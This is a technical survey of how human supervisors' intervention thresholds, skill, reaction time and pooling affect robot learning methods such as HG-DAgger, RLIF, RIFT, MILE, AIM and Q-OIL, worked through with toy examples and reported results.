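A supervisor who trusts a robot to recover from a mistake will let it pass and step in only if the robot doesn't recover. The human study in *Q-OIL* found signs of this. Eight participants each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, for a total of 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to assign every situation a value, V, which rises as the robot gets closer to finishing. The policy also let them compare each robot action with the best action available at that moment.

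The momentary quality of the robot's actions was nearly the same whether people intervened or not. Recent progress separated the two cases better, because V had usually levelled off or fallen before a takeover. The researchers found lower progress before takeovers for every participant and every task. They expressed this as a rule:

P(supervisor steps in at time t) = α if V(t) − V(t−k) < δ, and β otherwise

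The rule compares the robot's progress over the last k steps with a minimum, δ. If progress falls short, the chance of an intervention is α. Otherwise it is β, which is lower but not zero. Suppose k is 10 and δ is 0.02. If a robot's value rises from 0.10 to 0.16 in ten steps, the rule predicts that people will mostly leave it alone, even though it is still far from finishing. If another robot's value rises only from 0.60 to 0.61, it has stalled, and an intervention is more likely even though the robot is closer to its goal.

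The rule predicted interventions better than momentary quality did, but far from perfectly.

| Rule for predicting interventions | Share of its predictions that were right | Share of interventions it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Poor momentary action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

These figures imply that people intervened at 17.5% of the moments when the rule detected a stall and at about 4.6% of the others. For poor momentary actions, the rates are 11.4% and 6.9%. Momentary quality therefore helps predict interventions, but less than progress does.

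Two details make the finding less certain. As the procedure is described, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was unsuccessful or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the result partly reflects the instructions. The researchers also chose k and δ using held-out human data, and it is unclear whether they tested the rule on the same data. They fitted one k and one δ for everyone, so the rule describes a typical supervisor rather than each person's patience.

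In a second test, the researchers checked whether simulated supervisors that follow the rule lead to the same conclusions as real ones. Four people supervised six learning algorithms on two tasks. One of the six was the paper's own algorithm, which adds a bonus reward to the steps in which a person is correcting the robot. The researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate, then repeated the exercise with simulated supervisors. Simulated supervisors that intervened when progress stalled produced the same ranking as the real people (a rank correlation of 1.0). Those that reacted to individual poor actions, or intervened at random, produced rankings that matched less closely.

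A random ordering of six algorithms has a 1 in 720 chance of matching a given ranking, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But the human ranking is uncertain because it comes from only four people. With another four, two similar algorithms might have swapped places, and swapping two adjacent ones would lower the correlation to 0.94. The test also doesn't show whether the simulated supervisors intervened at the same moments as real ones. It supports using the rule to compare algorithms on tasks like these, which is a much narrower claim than saying the rule describes how people decide to intervene.

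Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, also studied what prompts a correction, using 3,585 corrections by 120 people in the shape-placing task. They trained a neural network on seven features of the robot's motion, including its efficiency, its direction and how clearly it revealed the robot's goal, to predict when people would step in. This network predicted corrections better than one that used only efficiency. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions in most comparisons, which suggests that people paid more attention to how the robot was moving than to how far it had left to go.

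The researchers conclude that people respond to the history of the motion as well as its current state. Their comparison shows that a single measure of efficiency misses part of what people react to, but it doesn't directly test whether history matters, because both networks had access to the whole path.

Only 6.5% of corrections in this experiment occurred in the first 70% of the robot's path. This doesn't necessarily mean that people were tolerant of mistakes. A shape heading for the wrong hole does no harm until the robot lets go, so people could wait to see where the robot was really going.

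### Slow reactions and distraction

A slow reaction delays every intervention by roughly the same number of seconds, so how much it distorts an estimate of the threshold depends on how quickly the situation is getting worse. Suppose the shared cost L starts at zero and rises at a constant rate. One supervisor acts the instant L reaches 2. Another decides to act when L reaches 1 but takes a second to do it. A third adds up L over time and acts when the total reaches 2, as in an accumulation model without noise.

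| Rise in L per second | Acts at once (θ = 2) | Acts one second late (θ = 1) | Adds up cost to a total of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The entries are the values of L when each supervisor takes over. If L always rises by 1 per second, the three supervisors look identical. When it rises faster or slower, only the first has a constant threshold. The second's apparent threshold increases linearly with the rate, and the slope is the delay in seconds. The third's increases with the square root of the rate. Researchers who record how fast L was rising can therefore check whether a supervisor stepped in late because of tolerance.

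Distraction has a less regular effect than slowness. It seems to slow the build-up of evidence, which produced the widest spread of response times in the table of four drivers. Bontje and colleagues describe a study of real crashes and near-crashes in which a braking model fitted better when it gave less weight to signs of danger while the driver was looking away from the road. In another study, mental load made pedestrians respond more weakly to evidence about approaching cars, and recordings of brain activity supported this interpretation.

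A distracted supervisor will probably intervene promptly at some times and very late at others, so an average can hide the problem. Dinparastdjadid found that the time available, the visual demands of a secondary task and the type of event affected fast and slow takeovers differently. She recommends that designers consider the slowest takeovers as well as the average. Data on where supervisors were looking would also help separate distraction from tolerance, although the drivers who hit the stationary object show that people can look at a danger and still fail to avoid it.

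### Skill at recovering

People also differ in what they can do once they have control. In the human study in *Q-OIL*, finishing the task took on average about 3.2 times as many steps after a supervisor's corrective action as after the best available action. For demonstrations, the ratio was 1.9. Measured from start to finish, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% left the robot further from its goal.

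A supervisor who expects to handle the recovery badly may hesitate, because stepping in would prevent less harm. But poor skill can also make someone step in earlier, because they need more time to recover. If a robot will hit something in ten seconds, someone who needs one second to recover can wait nine seconds to see whether the robot corrects itself, while someone who needs four seconds can wait only six.

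The recovery after a takeover helps show why a supervisor stepped in late. If it is quick and clean, that suggests the supervisor had time to spare. A clumsy recovery could reflect hesitation, but it could also reflect distraction, since someone who notices a problem late has a harder situation to correct.

### When skill sets the threshold

Researchers might mistake poor skill for a high or low threshold, but poor skill can also change the threshold itself. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) showed this for radiologists who diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. Like supervisors, the radiologists had to decide when the signs were bad enough to act. The study covered more than 4 million potential cases, according to SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows. Hospitals assigned patients to radiologists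 more or less at random, so the researchers could compare radiologists who had similar patients.

Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. If they had differed only in their thresholds, they would have missed fewer. The researchers explain this by differences in skill. Radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm, so a less accurate radiologist has good reason to diagnose on weaker signs. In the researchers' model, differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions, though that figure depends on the model's assumptions.

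In the robot arm and jar example, half of the arm's approaches are dangerous (L = 2) and half are nearly harmless (L = 0.5). Two supervisors care equally about harm and effort, and both would step in above L = 1 if they could see the cost exactly. Instead, each sees the true cost plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the skilled supervisor and 1 for the unskilled one. Stepping in is worthwhile when the expected cost is above 1, which happens when the chance of danger is above one in three. Bayes' rule converts this threshold into the apparent cost at which each supervisor should step in.

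| Supervisor | Acts when the apparent cost exceeds | Dangerous approaches stopped | Nearly harmless approaches stopped | All approaches stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled (error 0.5) | 1.13 | 96% | 10% | 53% |
| Unskilled (error 1) | 0.79 | 89% | 39% | 64% |

The unskilled supervisor intervenes more often and still misses more of the dangerous approaches, as the less skilled radiologists did. Fitting the threshold formula to enough of these data would give estimates of θ of 1.13 for one supervisor and 0.79 for the other. These estimates would correctly describe when each person acts, but it would be a mistake to infer from them that the unskilled supervisor cares more about broken jars.

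Poor skill can also raise the threshold. If only one approach in ten were dangerous, the best cut-offs would be 1.50 for the skilled supervisor and 2.25 for the unskilled one. The unskilled supervisor can't rely much on what they see, so they would do better to assume that an approach is harmless unless it looks very bad. They would then appear more lenient than the skilled supervisor, rather than stricter. To tell skill from strictness, researchers need to know which approaches really were dangerous, so that they can count missed dangers and needless interventions separately.

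## What each training method does with the threshold

A supervisor's threshold may reflect strictness, skill, trust or slow reactions, and most training methods can't distinguish between these causes. Some methods train the robot to copy what the supervisor did after stepping in, some treat the intervention as a penalty, and some use it only to decide what the robot tries next. The effects of each approach are easiest to see with one supervisor, without the complications of pooling interventions from several.

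Suppose a robot arm carrying a mug reaches the glass jar and can stay still (L = 0), take a wide path (L = 0.5), take a close path (L = 1.5) or brush against the jar (L = 2.5). Without noise, the strict supervisor (θ = 1) stops the arm when it takes the close path or brushes the jar, while the lenient one (θ = 2) stops it only when it brushes the jar.

### Copying corrections

HG-DAgger, the method of Kelly and colleagues, trains the policy to copy what the expert did while in control. Each round of supervision adds the data

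D = {(o_t, a_t) : x_t is outside P}

Here x_t is the situation at time t, P is the permitted set, o_t is the robot's sensor reading and a_t is the expert's action. The threshold determines which situations enter the dataset D, but the training step is ordinary imitation and does not use it. With the lenient supervisor, D contains no corrections of the close path, so training on D won't correct a policy that already tends to take that path.

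In their driving experiment, Kelly and colleagues began with 10,000 expert actions from ordinary driving and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds, except the last, which produced fewer because the car could by then avoid unsafe situations without help. A more lenient expert would have taken longer to supply 2,000 actions, and the corrections would have started from worse positions.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of those worse starting positions. They used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid robot on three equal-sized datasets that differed in how long the expert waited before intervening. In their framework, a longer delay means a higher threshold on accumulated error. The humanoid is too hard for people to control, so a trained policy served as the expert, and the error of each robot action was its squared difference from the expert's action.

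| Average delay | Reward (± 1 standard deviation) | Termination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 ± 194 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3714 ± 310 | 4.33 |
| High | 3343 ± 323 | 6.69 |

Training on the high-delay data gave 20% less reward than training on the low-delay data and about three times as many terminations (the termination rates are probably percentages). The datasets were the same size, so the quantity of expert data can't explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues argue that a late correction shows how to recover from a large error but not how to avoid it. For example, an expert who takes over just before a robot hits a tree teaches it to swerve away from trees, but not to stay on the path.

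In practice, a lenient supervisor who watches for a fixed time also provides fewer corrections, so leniency could harm training more than it did in this experiment. However, the simulated expert measured every error exactly and always acted well once in control. The experiment shows that late corrections can be worse for training, but the size of the effect may differ with human supervisors.

Even timely corrections don't necessarily teach a robot to avoid needing them. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which a robot can go left or right at a fork. If it goes left, the expert always takes over and demonstrates the way out. A policy that goes left and then copies the expert's way out perfectly has an imitation error of zero, although the expert has to intervene every time. A policy that goes right also has an imitation error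 of zero and never needs help, but training the robot to copy corrections doesn't favor it.

HG-DAgger also uses the expert's threshold indirectly, to estimate which situations are risky for the trained policy. It trains several neural networks and measures how much their outputs disagree, which Kelly and colleagues call doubt. They record the doubt at each intervention and average the last quarter of these values to get a cut-off, τ. Situations with more doubt than τ count as risky. A strict expert intervenes in milder situations, where the networks probably disagree less, which would lower τ and make more situations count as risky. Kelly and colleagues used τ only to assess the trained policy, but suggest it could later be used to decide when to hand control to a more cautious controller.

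### Treating silence as approval

Expert Intervention Learning also uses the periods when the supervisor does nothing. It learns a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, where a higher score is worse, and the policy chooses the action with the lowest score. The log provides three kinds of constraint:

- While the supervisor leaves the robot alone, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- In the last few steps before an intervention, Q(s, a) > B.
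- While the supervisor is in control, the supervisor's action has a lower score than any other action.

A score Q on the wrong side of the threshold B adds a penalty equal to its distance from B. The penalty is max(0, Q − B) for steps that should be acceptable and max(0, B − Q) for steps that should be bad. A third penalty applies when the supervisor's own action doesn't have the lowest score.

Spencer and colleagues set B to zero during training, but the supervisor's threshold still determines which steps the method labels acceptable. The method labels the close path bad when it trains on the strict supervisor's log and acceptable when it trains on the lenient one's. Once the wide and close paths both score below B, the first two penalties are zero for both, so they don't steer the arm towards the wide path, even though its shared cost is lower. The choice then depends on the copied actions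 or on how the scoring function generalises from other situations.

In a test with a physical one-tenth-scale car and a human expert, the extra constraints made driving smoother. To learn a right turn without collisions, HG-DAgger needed 223 expert samples and Expert Intervention Learning needed 311. After 24 rounds, however, HG-DAgger's steering had a jerkiness of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human. Spencer and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, while their method also learned from smooth driving during which the expert did not intervene.

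They also varied the threshold by giving a simulated expert five settings from strict to lenient, and measured the error after 200 time steps. An intermediate threshold worked best. The strictest expert had to supply more samples and prevented the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, while the most lenient one gave it too little feedback. In the humanoid experiment the lowest delay was best, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Zhu and colleagues gave each policy the same amount of expert data, so strictness couldn't increase the expert's workload, and even their low-delay expert waited for some error to build up. Both experiments suggest that very lenient supervision slows learning.

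The method also depends on how many steps before an intervention count as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15, about three metres of driving, to match how far ahead the car planned. If a supervisor waits longer than that to intervene, the method labels some of the robot's mistakes as acceptable. Zhu and colleagues found that this can seriously hurt performance. On the high-delay humanoid data, Expert Intervention Learning earned a reward of 2433, compared with 3344 for HG-DAgger. On a simulated motorway with human supervisors, it travelled 130 units of distance and crashed or left the road in every run, while HG-DAgger travelled 510 units and did so in 85% of runs.

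These failures occurred even though Zhu and colleagues treated only the steps more than 30 before an intervention as good. But on a simulated roundabout, Expert Intervention Learning completed the task as often as HG-DAgger (61%) and had fewer terminations (30% compared with 36%). Learning from silence can therefore still help when interventions are delayed. Zhu and colleagues' own method, LfDI, uses information about the length of each delay to correct for it.

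An inconsistent supervisor can cause learning to stall. Spencer and colleagues trained a network to act as the expert in a car-racing game, and it often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike. With this expert, both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. A supervisor who applies a moderate threshold inconsistently could therefore be harder to learn from than one who is consistently a little too strict.

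### Penalising interventions

A robot can also learn from the intervention alone, without copying the supervisor. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. The robot then uses reinforcement learning to adjust its policy to increase the total reward it expects. Each future reward is multiplied by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, an intervention 50 steps away counts as −0.61, so training also discourages situations that lead to an intervention much later.

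A robot that learns to avoid interventions can learn from someone who recognises mistakes but can't correct them well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard, whereas one that learns to avoid the intervention can stay out of near-collisions. In simulations, their method performed on average two to three times as well as the best methods in the DAgger family, and the advantage was larger when the supervisor's own actions were poor. They also trained a real robot arm with a human supervisor.

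The robot's objective now depends on the supervisor's threshold. The arm's four options earn rewards of 0, 0, −1 and −1 with the strict supervisor, and 0, 0, 0 and −1 with the lenient one. More training with the lenient supervisor will not teach the arm to prefer the wide path to the close one, because both earn the maximum reward. The simulated supervisors of Luo and colleagues have a similar threshold, δ. They intervene with a probability such as 0.95 when the robot's action is worse than the expert's by that margin, so a smaller δ makes them stricter.

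Noise in a supervisor's decisions makes the reward less abrupt. Under the threshold formula with σ = 0.5, the expected reward for each option is minus the probability of an intervention:

| Supervisor | Stay still | Wide path | Close path | Brush the jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (θ = 1) | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.84 | −0.999 |
| Lenient (θ = 2) | −0.00003 | −0.001 | −0.16 | −0.84 |

The lenient supervisor now occasionally stops the arm on the close path, which gives it some reason to avoid that path. But the strict supervisor sometimes intervenes even on the wide path, which also gives the arm a reason to stay still. If nothing rewards the arm for delivering the mug, staying still is the best policy under either supervisor.

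### How the threshold limits the choice of policies

Pronovost and colleagues analyse what a robot can learn from interventions alone. They consider a supervisor who has only an emergency stop and uses it according to the rule

φ(s, a) = 1 if Q\*(s, a\*) − Q\*(s, a) > B, and 0 otherwise

Here φ is the probability of an intervention, and Q\*(s, a) is the total reward the robot would earn by taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. If the best action is a\*, the robot loses Q\*(s, a\*) − Q\*(s, a) by choosing a instead. B is the largest loss the supervisor accepts at any one step, so a lenient supervisor has a large B.

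To see which policies satisfy this supervisor, Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Call this frequency d(s, a). The policy's intervention rate is the average of φ weighted by these frequencies:

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

If two policies have an intervention rate of zero, so does any mixture of their frequencies. Avoiding interventions therefore usually leaves a range of possible policies. The possible frequencies form a many-sided solid, and the policies with the fewest interventions form one of its faces, which may be a single corner.

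The size of this face depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy remains. If the supervisor objects to just one action in one situation, almost every policy that avoids it remains. Provided some policy avoids interventions altogether, the face can only stay the same or grow as B rises, because the rule forbids less. Policies in the face must also avoid any action that leads to a situation where an intervention is unavoidable, even if the supervisor wouldn't react to the action itself. For example, a car that drives too fast towards an icy bend may have no acceptable action left when it gets there.

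Performance depends on how much the remaining policies differ in true reward. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by the largest difference between any two of these policies. If that difference is small, any policy that avoids interventions is good enough, but if it is large, a robot that avoids interventions may still be unable to do its job.

Under the rule, a policy that avoids interventions loses at most B at each step, so its total loss, discounted by a factor γ per step, is at most B / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this limit is 100 times B. A supervisor who seems slightly lenient at each step can therefore accept a policy that performs very badly overall.

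Suppose a simulated lunar lander would earn 100 points by landing from its current position, and each step of delay reduces this by 1%. Hovering for one more step then loses about 1 point. A supervisor with a threshold of B = 3 never objects, even if the lander hovers forever and loses all 100 points. A supervisor with B = 0.5 objects at the first unnecessary delay.

The lander that learned to stay away from the ground had a supervisor with a narrower rule, against fast descents, but the result was the same. A human supervisor might have stopped the hovering, because people in the *Q-OIL* study tended to intervene when progress stalled. Rules applied to each step separately may therefore overstate how often this failure would occur with human supervisors, although a person watching only for danger could still allow it.

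### How the prior policy or randomness fills the gap

When many policies avoid interventions, another part of the training method has to choose between them. RLIF normally uses a form of reinforcement learning that adds a small reward for randomness, so the robot keeps trying different actions. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as this extra reward becomes very small, the method selects the most random policy that avoids interventions. In effect, it treats all policies that avoid interventions as equally good at the task.

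Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), instead keeps the robot close to its prior policy, the one it had before it learned from interventions. At each step the robot receives

−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term penalises interventions. The second uses KL, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to penalise the new policy π for differing from the prior policy π₀. The constant ω sets the strength of the second penalty and is small, usually 0.001 for the lander. As ω approaches zero, RIFT selects the intervention-free policy that makes the actions favoured by the prior policy most likely, while still allowing some randomness.

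For a single choice, this amounts to removing the forbidden options and scaling up the prior probabilities of the others until they add up to 100%. Suppose the arm's prior policy stays still 1% of the time, takes the wide path 19%, takes the close path 60% and brushes the jar 20%. Ignoring noise in the supervisor's decisions, the two methods give these results:

| Supervisor and method | Stay still | Wide path | Close path | Brush the jar |
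|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, randomness | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Strict, prior policy | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Lenient, randomness | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Lenient, prior policy | 1% | 24% | 75% | 0% |

With the strict supervisor, the prior policy is clearly the better guide, since the arm nearly always delivers the mug, and does so safely. With the lenient supervisor, the prior policy still keeps the arm working, but the arm passes too near the jar three times out of four. Training did not correct this because the supervisor never objected to it. A lenient supervisor therefore leaves more of the prior policy in place, including its faults.

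Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT's objective, when solved exactly, never gives a higher intervention rate than the prior policy and gives a lower one whenever improvement is possible. A reward for randomness has no such guarantee, and too large a reward can raise the intervention rate. They also prove that no way of choosing among the remaining policies is best for every task. RIFT works well when the prior policy contains useful information that the interventions lack. When the researchers built a prior policy using only the intervention signal, it succeeded nearly 50% of the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate.

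With more informative priors, RIFT did better than RLIF on the lander, a running robot and a walking robot, especially when B was large. In one set of tests, the supervisor's stop came a fixed number of steps late. These are the lander's success rates, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% ± 16 | 99% ± 0 |
| 8 | 27% ± 25 | 100% ± 0 |
| 20 | 35% ± 27 | 99% ± 0 |
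| 32 | 1% ± 2 | 99% ± 0 |
| 64 | 2% ± 3 | 99% ± 1 |

RIFT also worked with a supervisor who randomly missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop, succeeding 95% of the time compared with 20% for RLIF. Random misses are less harmful than leniency in one important respect, because a supervisor who misses most bad steps still penalises each kind of bad behaviour occasionally. The policies that avoid all interventions are therefore the same as they would be if the supervisor missed nothing. A lenient supervisor never penalises the milder faults, so collecting more data won't reveal them.

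Unnecessary stops did more damage. When they affected 99% of successful runs, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's. An unnecessary stop ends the run, so the robot never sees what would have come next.

Pronovost and colleagues found that even the way an algorithm treats a stopped run can change the objective. If it treats the stop as the end of the run, the robot loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. In one test they removed the penalty for interventions, but the lander still learned to avoid them and its success rate collapsed. They solved this by adding an estimate of the reward the rest of the run would have earned. A designer who believes that interventions carry no penalty should therefore check how the algorithm accounts for reward after a stop.

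All the supervisors in these experiments were simulated, most of them using a policy trained on the true reward. The researchers say simulation let them control the supervisors' behaviour precisely. The comparison with RLIF used only emergency stops and treated RLIF as RIFT without the link to the prior policy. In the original RLIF, the supervisor can take over for a few steps, and the robot learns from those steps too. The experiments give strong evidence that a good prior policy helps when interventions provide little information about the task. They don't show how large the set of acceptable policies would be with a human supervisor, or whether RIFT would beat the original RLIF by the same margin.

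### Modelling the decision to step in

MILE, the method of Korkmaz and Bıyık, builds their model of the supervisor's decision into the training itself. To do this, they rewrite the model in terms of policies. For one possible human action a_h and one expected robot action a_r, the formula becomes

P(supervisor steps in) = Φ(ln π_h(a_h) − ln π_h(a_r) − c)

Here π_h is the human's own policy, so the formula compares how likely the human is to choose each action. The full version averages over the actions the human might take and those they expect from the robot. As before, c is the effort of stepping in, which is set by hand.

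MILE trains two neural networks together. One is the policy, which replaces π_h in the formula, and the other predicts what the human expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both so that the formula predicts when the human intervened. It also teaches the policy to copy the human's actions, with equal weight on the two goals. Unlike Expert Intervention Learning, MILE treats a lack of intervention as graded evidence about the robot's action, because the human is likely to leave a small fault uncorrected when c is high.

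This works well if the threshold c is right, but an error in c carries over into the policy. Suppose training assumes c = 1, and the human would be 2.7 times as likely to choose their own action as the robot's, so the difference between the log probabilities is 1. A lenient supervisor whose true c is 2 intervenes 16% of the time, since Φ(1 − 2) = 0.16. With c = 1, the formula gives that rate only if the difference is 0, so the policy learns that the two actions are equally good.

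A strict supervisor with a true c of 0 steps in 84% of the time, and the formula converts that rate to a difference of 2. The trained policy is then 7.4 times as likely to choose the human's action as the robot's, instead of 2.7 times. Copying the supervisor's actions limits these errors but doesn't remove them, particularly when a lenient supervisor provides few actions to copy.

In simulation, Korkmaz and Bıyık adjusted c to keep interventions below 30%, and MILE performed best or tied for best on all four tasks after 15 episodes. The simulated supervisors followed the formula MILE assumes, so these results show how efficiently it can learn when its model of the supervisor is correct, but not how much harm a wrong c does. Korkmaz and Bıyık's study with ten people can't show that either, because it assumed the same c for everyone.

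### Learning when to request help

The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time if the robot can learn when to request help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces a method for this called AIM. A person first supervises some runs in the usual way. The robot then learns a score that predicts whether the person would intervene, and requests help whenever the score exceeds a cut-off, β.

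AIM trains the score on situations where the person was in control. It gives the person's action a target of −1, and gives the robot's current action a target of +1 if the squared difference between the two actions exceeds a second cut-off, ε. As the robot learns to act like the person, fewer of its actions pass ε, and it requests help less often. A further training term spreads the scores to earlier situations, so the robot can request help before a mistake happens.

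In AIM, the person's threshold matters mainly in the first phase, because it determines which situations the robot can compare. A lenient supervisor's log would contain no examples from the close path past the jar, so the robot would have little direct evidence that it should request help there. After that phase, AIM replaces the person's threshold with a different kind, its own cut-offs for when the person takes over and when they hand control back.

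The new cut-off measures how much the actions differ, not how much harm they might do. If ε is 0.05 and a car's steering differs from the person's by 0.3, the squared difference is 0.09, and AIM counts this as a reason for help whether the car is beside a wall or on an empty road. A supervisor with a threshold on shared cost would treat the two situations differently. The situations in the log may correct for some of this, since people tend to take over where errors matter, but the training target itself does not measure harm.

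Cai and colleagues compared AIM with Thrifty-DAgger, which requests help when the robot's networks disagree. They report that AIM improved the burden of human takeovers and learning efficiency by 40%. In one of their driving examples, the car in front turned suddenly and the person judged intervention necessary, but disagreement between the networks stayed low. Later, the person trusted a more experienced policy to handle a bend, but the disagreement would have triggered a request for help. These examples show that a learned criterion can match a person's interventions better than network disagreement does, but not that it would reproduce the differences between a strict person and a lenient one.

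### Using interventions to guide exploration

*Q-OIL* separates the supervisor's interventions from the goal of training. The robot receives a task reward, usually 1 when it succeeds and 0 otherwise. During training it also receives a bonus, b, for steps the supervisor controls, which encourages it to try similar actions.

A simple bonus could teach the robot to get into trouble to receive help, because ordinary reinforcement learning passes the value of later rewards back to earlier actions. If the bonus b is 0.5, γ is 0.99 and the supervisor takes over for one step, the mistake that caused the takeover gains 0.495. RLIF avoids this by giving the same mistake a reward of −1.

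Q-OIL avoids it by learning two estimates of the value of an action:

Q_task(s, a) = task reward + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) = task reward + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The robot uses the second estimate, Q_opt, to choose what to do. Both estimates use Q_task, which contains no bonus, to value everything that happens later. The bonus therefore adds 0.5 to the value of the supervisor's correction without raising the value of the mistake before it. In simulated tests, the method worked with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas a version with a single estimate failed when the bonus was large.

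A strict supervisor gives the robot more guidance, while a lenient one leaves it to learn more on its own. Given enough time, both robots should pursue the same task reward, so the threshold affects their learning speed more than their goal. The bonus also has less influence as interventions stop. If the supervisor is in control for 30% of the first 10,000 steps and none of the next 10,000, bonus steps make up 15% of the stored data.

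The threshold may still have a lasting effect for two reasons. A very strict supervisor may continue to intervene after the robot has learned the task, so the bonus never disappears. The algorithm also trains the policy to copy the supervisor's actions, with a weight of about 0.1 that stays fixed even when interventions become rare. Both effects may be small, but together they make the final policy depend partly on who supervised it.

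In a comparison of six algorithms with four people, Q-OIL had the highest success rates, while RLIF failed to learn either task within the limits of 8,000 and 12,000 steps. On two tasks with a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% and 70% of attempts, compared with 0% and 30% for a method that combined the task reward with copying but had no bonus. People controlled the robot for 18.1% and 10.7% of training steps with Q-OIL, and for 25.2% and 23.8% with the other method.

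The researchers tested different rules for when to intervene and different levels of skill in making corrections, but they didn't vary a supervisor's strictness while keeping everything else the same. The claim that strictness mainly affects speed therefore rests more on how the algorithm works than on a direct test.

This method also depends on the task reward including everything that matters. If the arm earns 1 point for delivering the mug and loses nothing for breaking the jar, the strict supervisor's objections will influence what the arm tries but not what counts as success. Separating the threshold from the goal protects the robot from an overcautious supervisor, but it can also discard a warning about a harm that the reward leaves out.

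### What the threshold fixes

The same supervisor can therefore have quite different effects on the finished policy:

| Method | What the threshold fixes | Effect of a stricter supervisor | Effect of a more lenient supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The data | More corrections of small errors, fewer of large ones | Late corrections that don't show how to avoid errors |
| Expert Intervention Learning | A boundary between acceptable and bad behaviour | A smaller acceptable region | A larger region, with some mistakes labelled as good |
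| RLIF | The objective | Fewer policies to choose from, and possibly a reason to do nothing | More policies that earn full reward, with randomness choosing among them |
| RIFT | The objective, together with the prior policy | Larger changes to the prior policy | More of the prior policy's faults survive |
| MILE | The data, which the method interprets using an assumed c | Faults look worse than they are | Faults look milder than they are |
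| AIM | The first data, before the algorithm's own boundary takes over | More situations in which the robot can learn to request help | Fewer such situations |
| Q-OIL | Which actions the robot explores | More guidance | Slower learning |

If the threshold is wrong, it is easier to relax a strict supervisor's log than to tighten a lenient one's. Someone could review the strict supervisor's interventions and remove the penalty from those on the close path. The lenient supervisor intervened on neither the close path nor the wide one, so the log doesn't distinguish between them, and someone would have to judge the behaviour again to make it stricter.

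## What happens when supervisors are pooled

A company with many robots needs many supervisors, and their interventions often end up in one dataset. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, for example, trains its first shared policy on human demonstrations and then on takeovers from several robots. A policy trained on several people's takeovers reflects a mixture of their thresholds for taking over. The mixture depends on who watched which behaviour and how much data each person supplied.

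### When everyone watches the same behaviour

Suppose every supervisor in a team watches the same clips, and each steps in whenever the shared cost L exceeds their threshold. The pooled intervention rate, meaning the share of viewings in which someone steps in, is then

pooled rate at cost L = share of supervisors whose threshold is below L

If ten supervisors have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, 30% of them step in for a clip with a cost L of 3.5, and 70% for one with a cost of 7.5. This rate can't fall as the cost rises, because anyone who steps in for the milder clip also steps in for the worse one. Pooled data therefore rank behaviour correctly, except that two clips tie when no threshold lies between their costs. Noise in people's decisions removes the ties, because each person's chance of stepping in then rises steadily with the cost.

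The rate is a poor measure of how much worse one clip is than another. If nine of the ten thresholds lay between 1 and 2, the rate would rise from 0 to 90% over that range and then stay flat until the last threshold.

Pooling also hides disagreement. Suppose thresholds across a large team follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and everyone has the same noise σ. The pooled chance of an intervention is

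Φ((L − m) / √(σ² + τ²))

This is exactly the curve for one supervisor with threshold m and noise √(σ² + τ²). With σ = 0.5 and τ = 1.2, a team of fairly steady supervisors who disagree produces the same curve as one supervisor with a noise of 1.3. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe a similar effect in language models, where training on many users' choices fits the preferences of a single "mythical" user.

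### When exposure differs

Supervisor A steps in when a behaviour's error exceeds 2, and supervisor B when it exceeds 6. Behaviour X has an error of 3 and behaviour Y has an error of 5, so A stops both and B stops neither. When their data are pooled, the intervention rate for each behaviour is the share of its occurrences that A watched.

| Behaviour | Shared cost | Share watched by A | Share watched by B | Pooled intervention rate |
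|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 90% |
| Y | 5 | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 20% |

Y is worse but looks much better, so a robot trained to avoid interventions would choose it. Collecting more data on the same schedule would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

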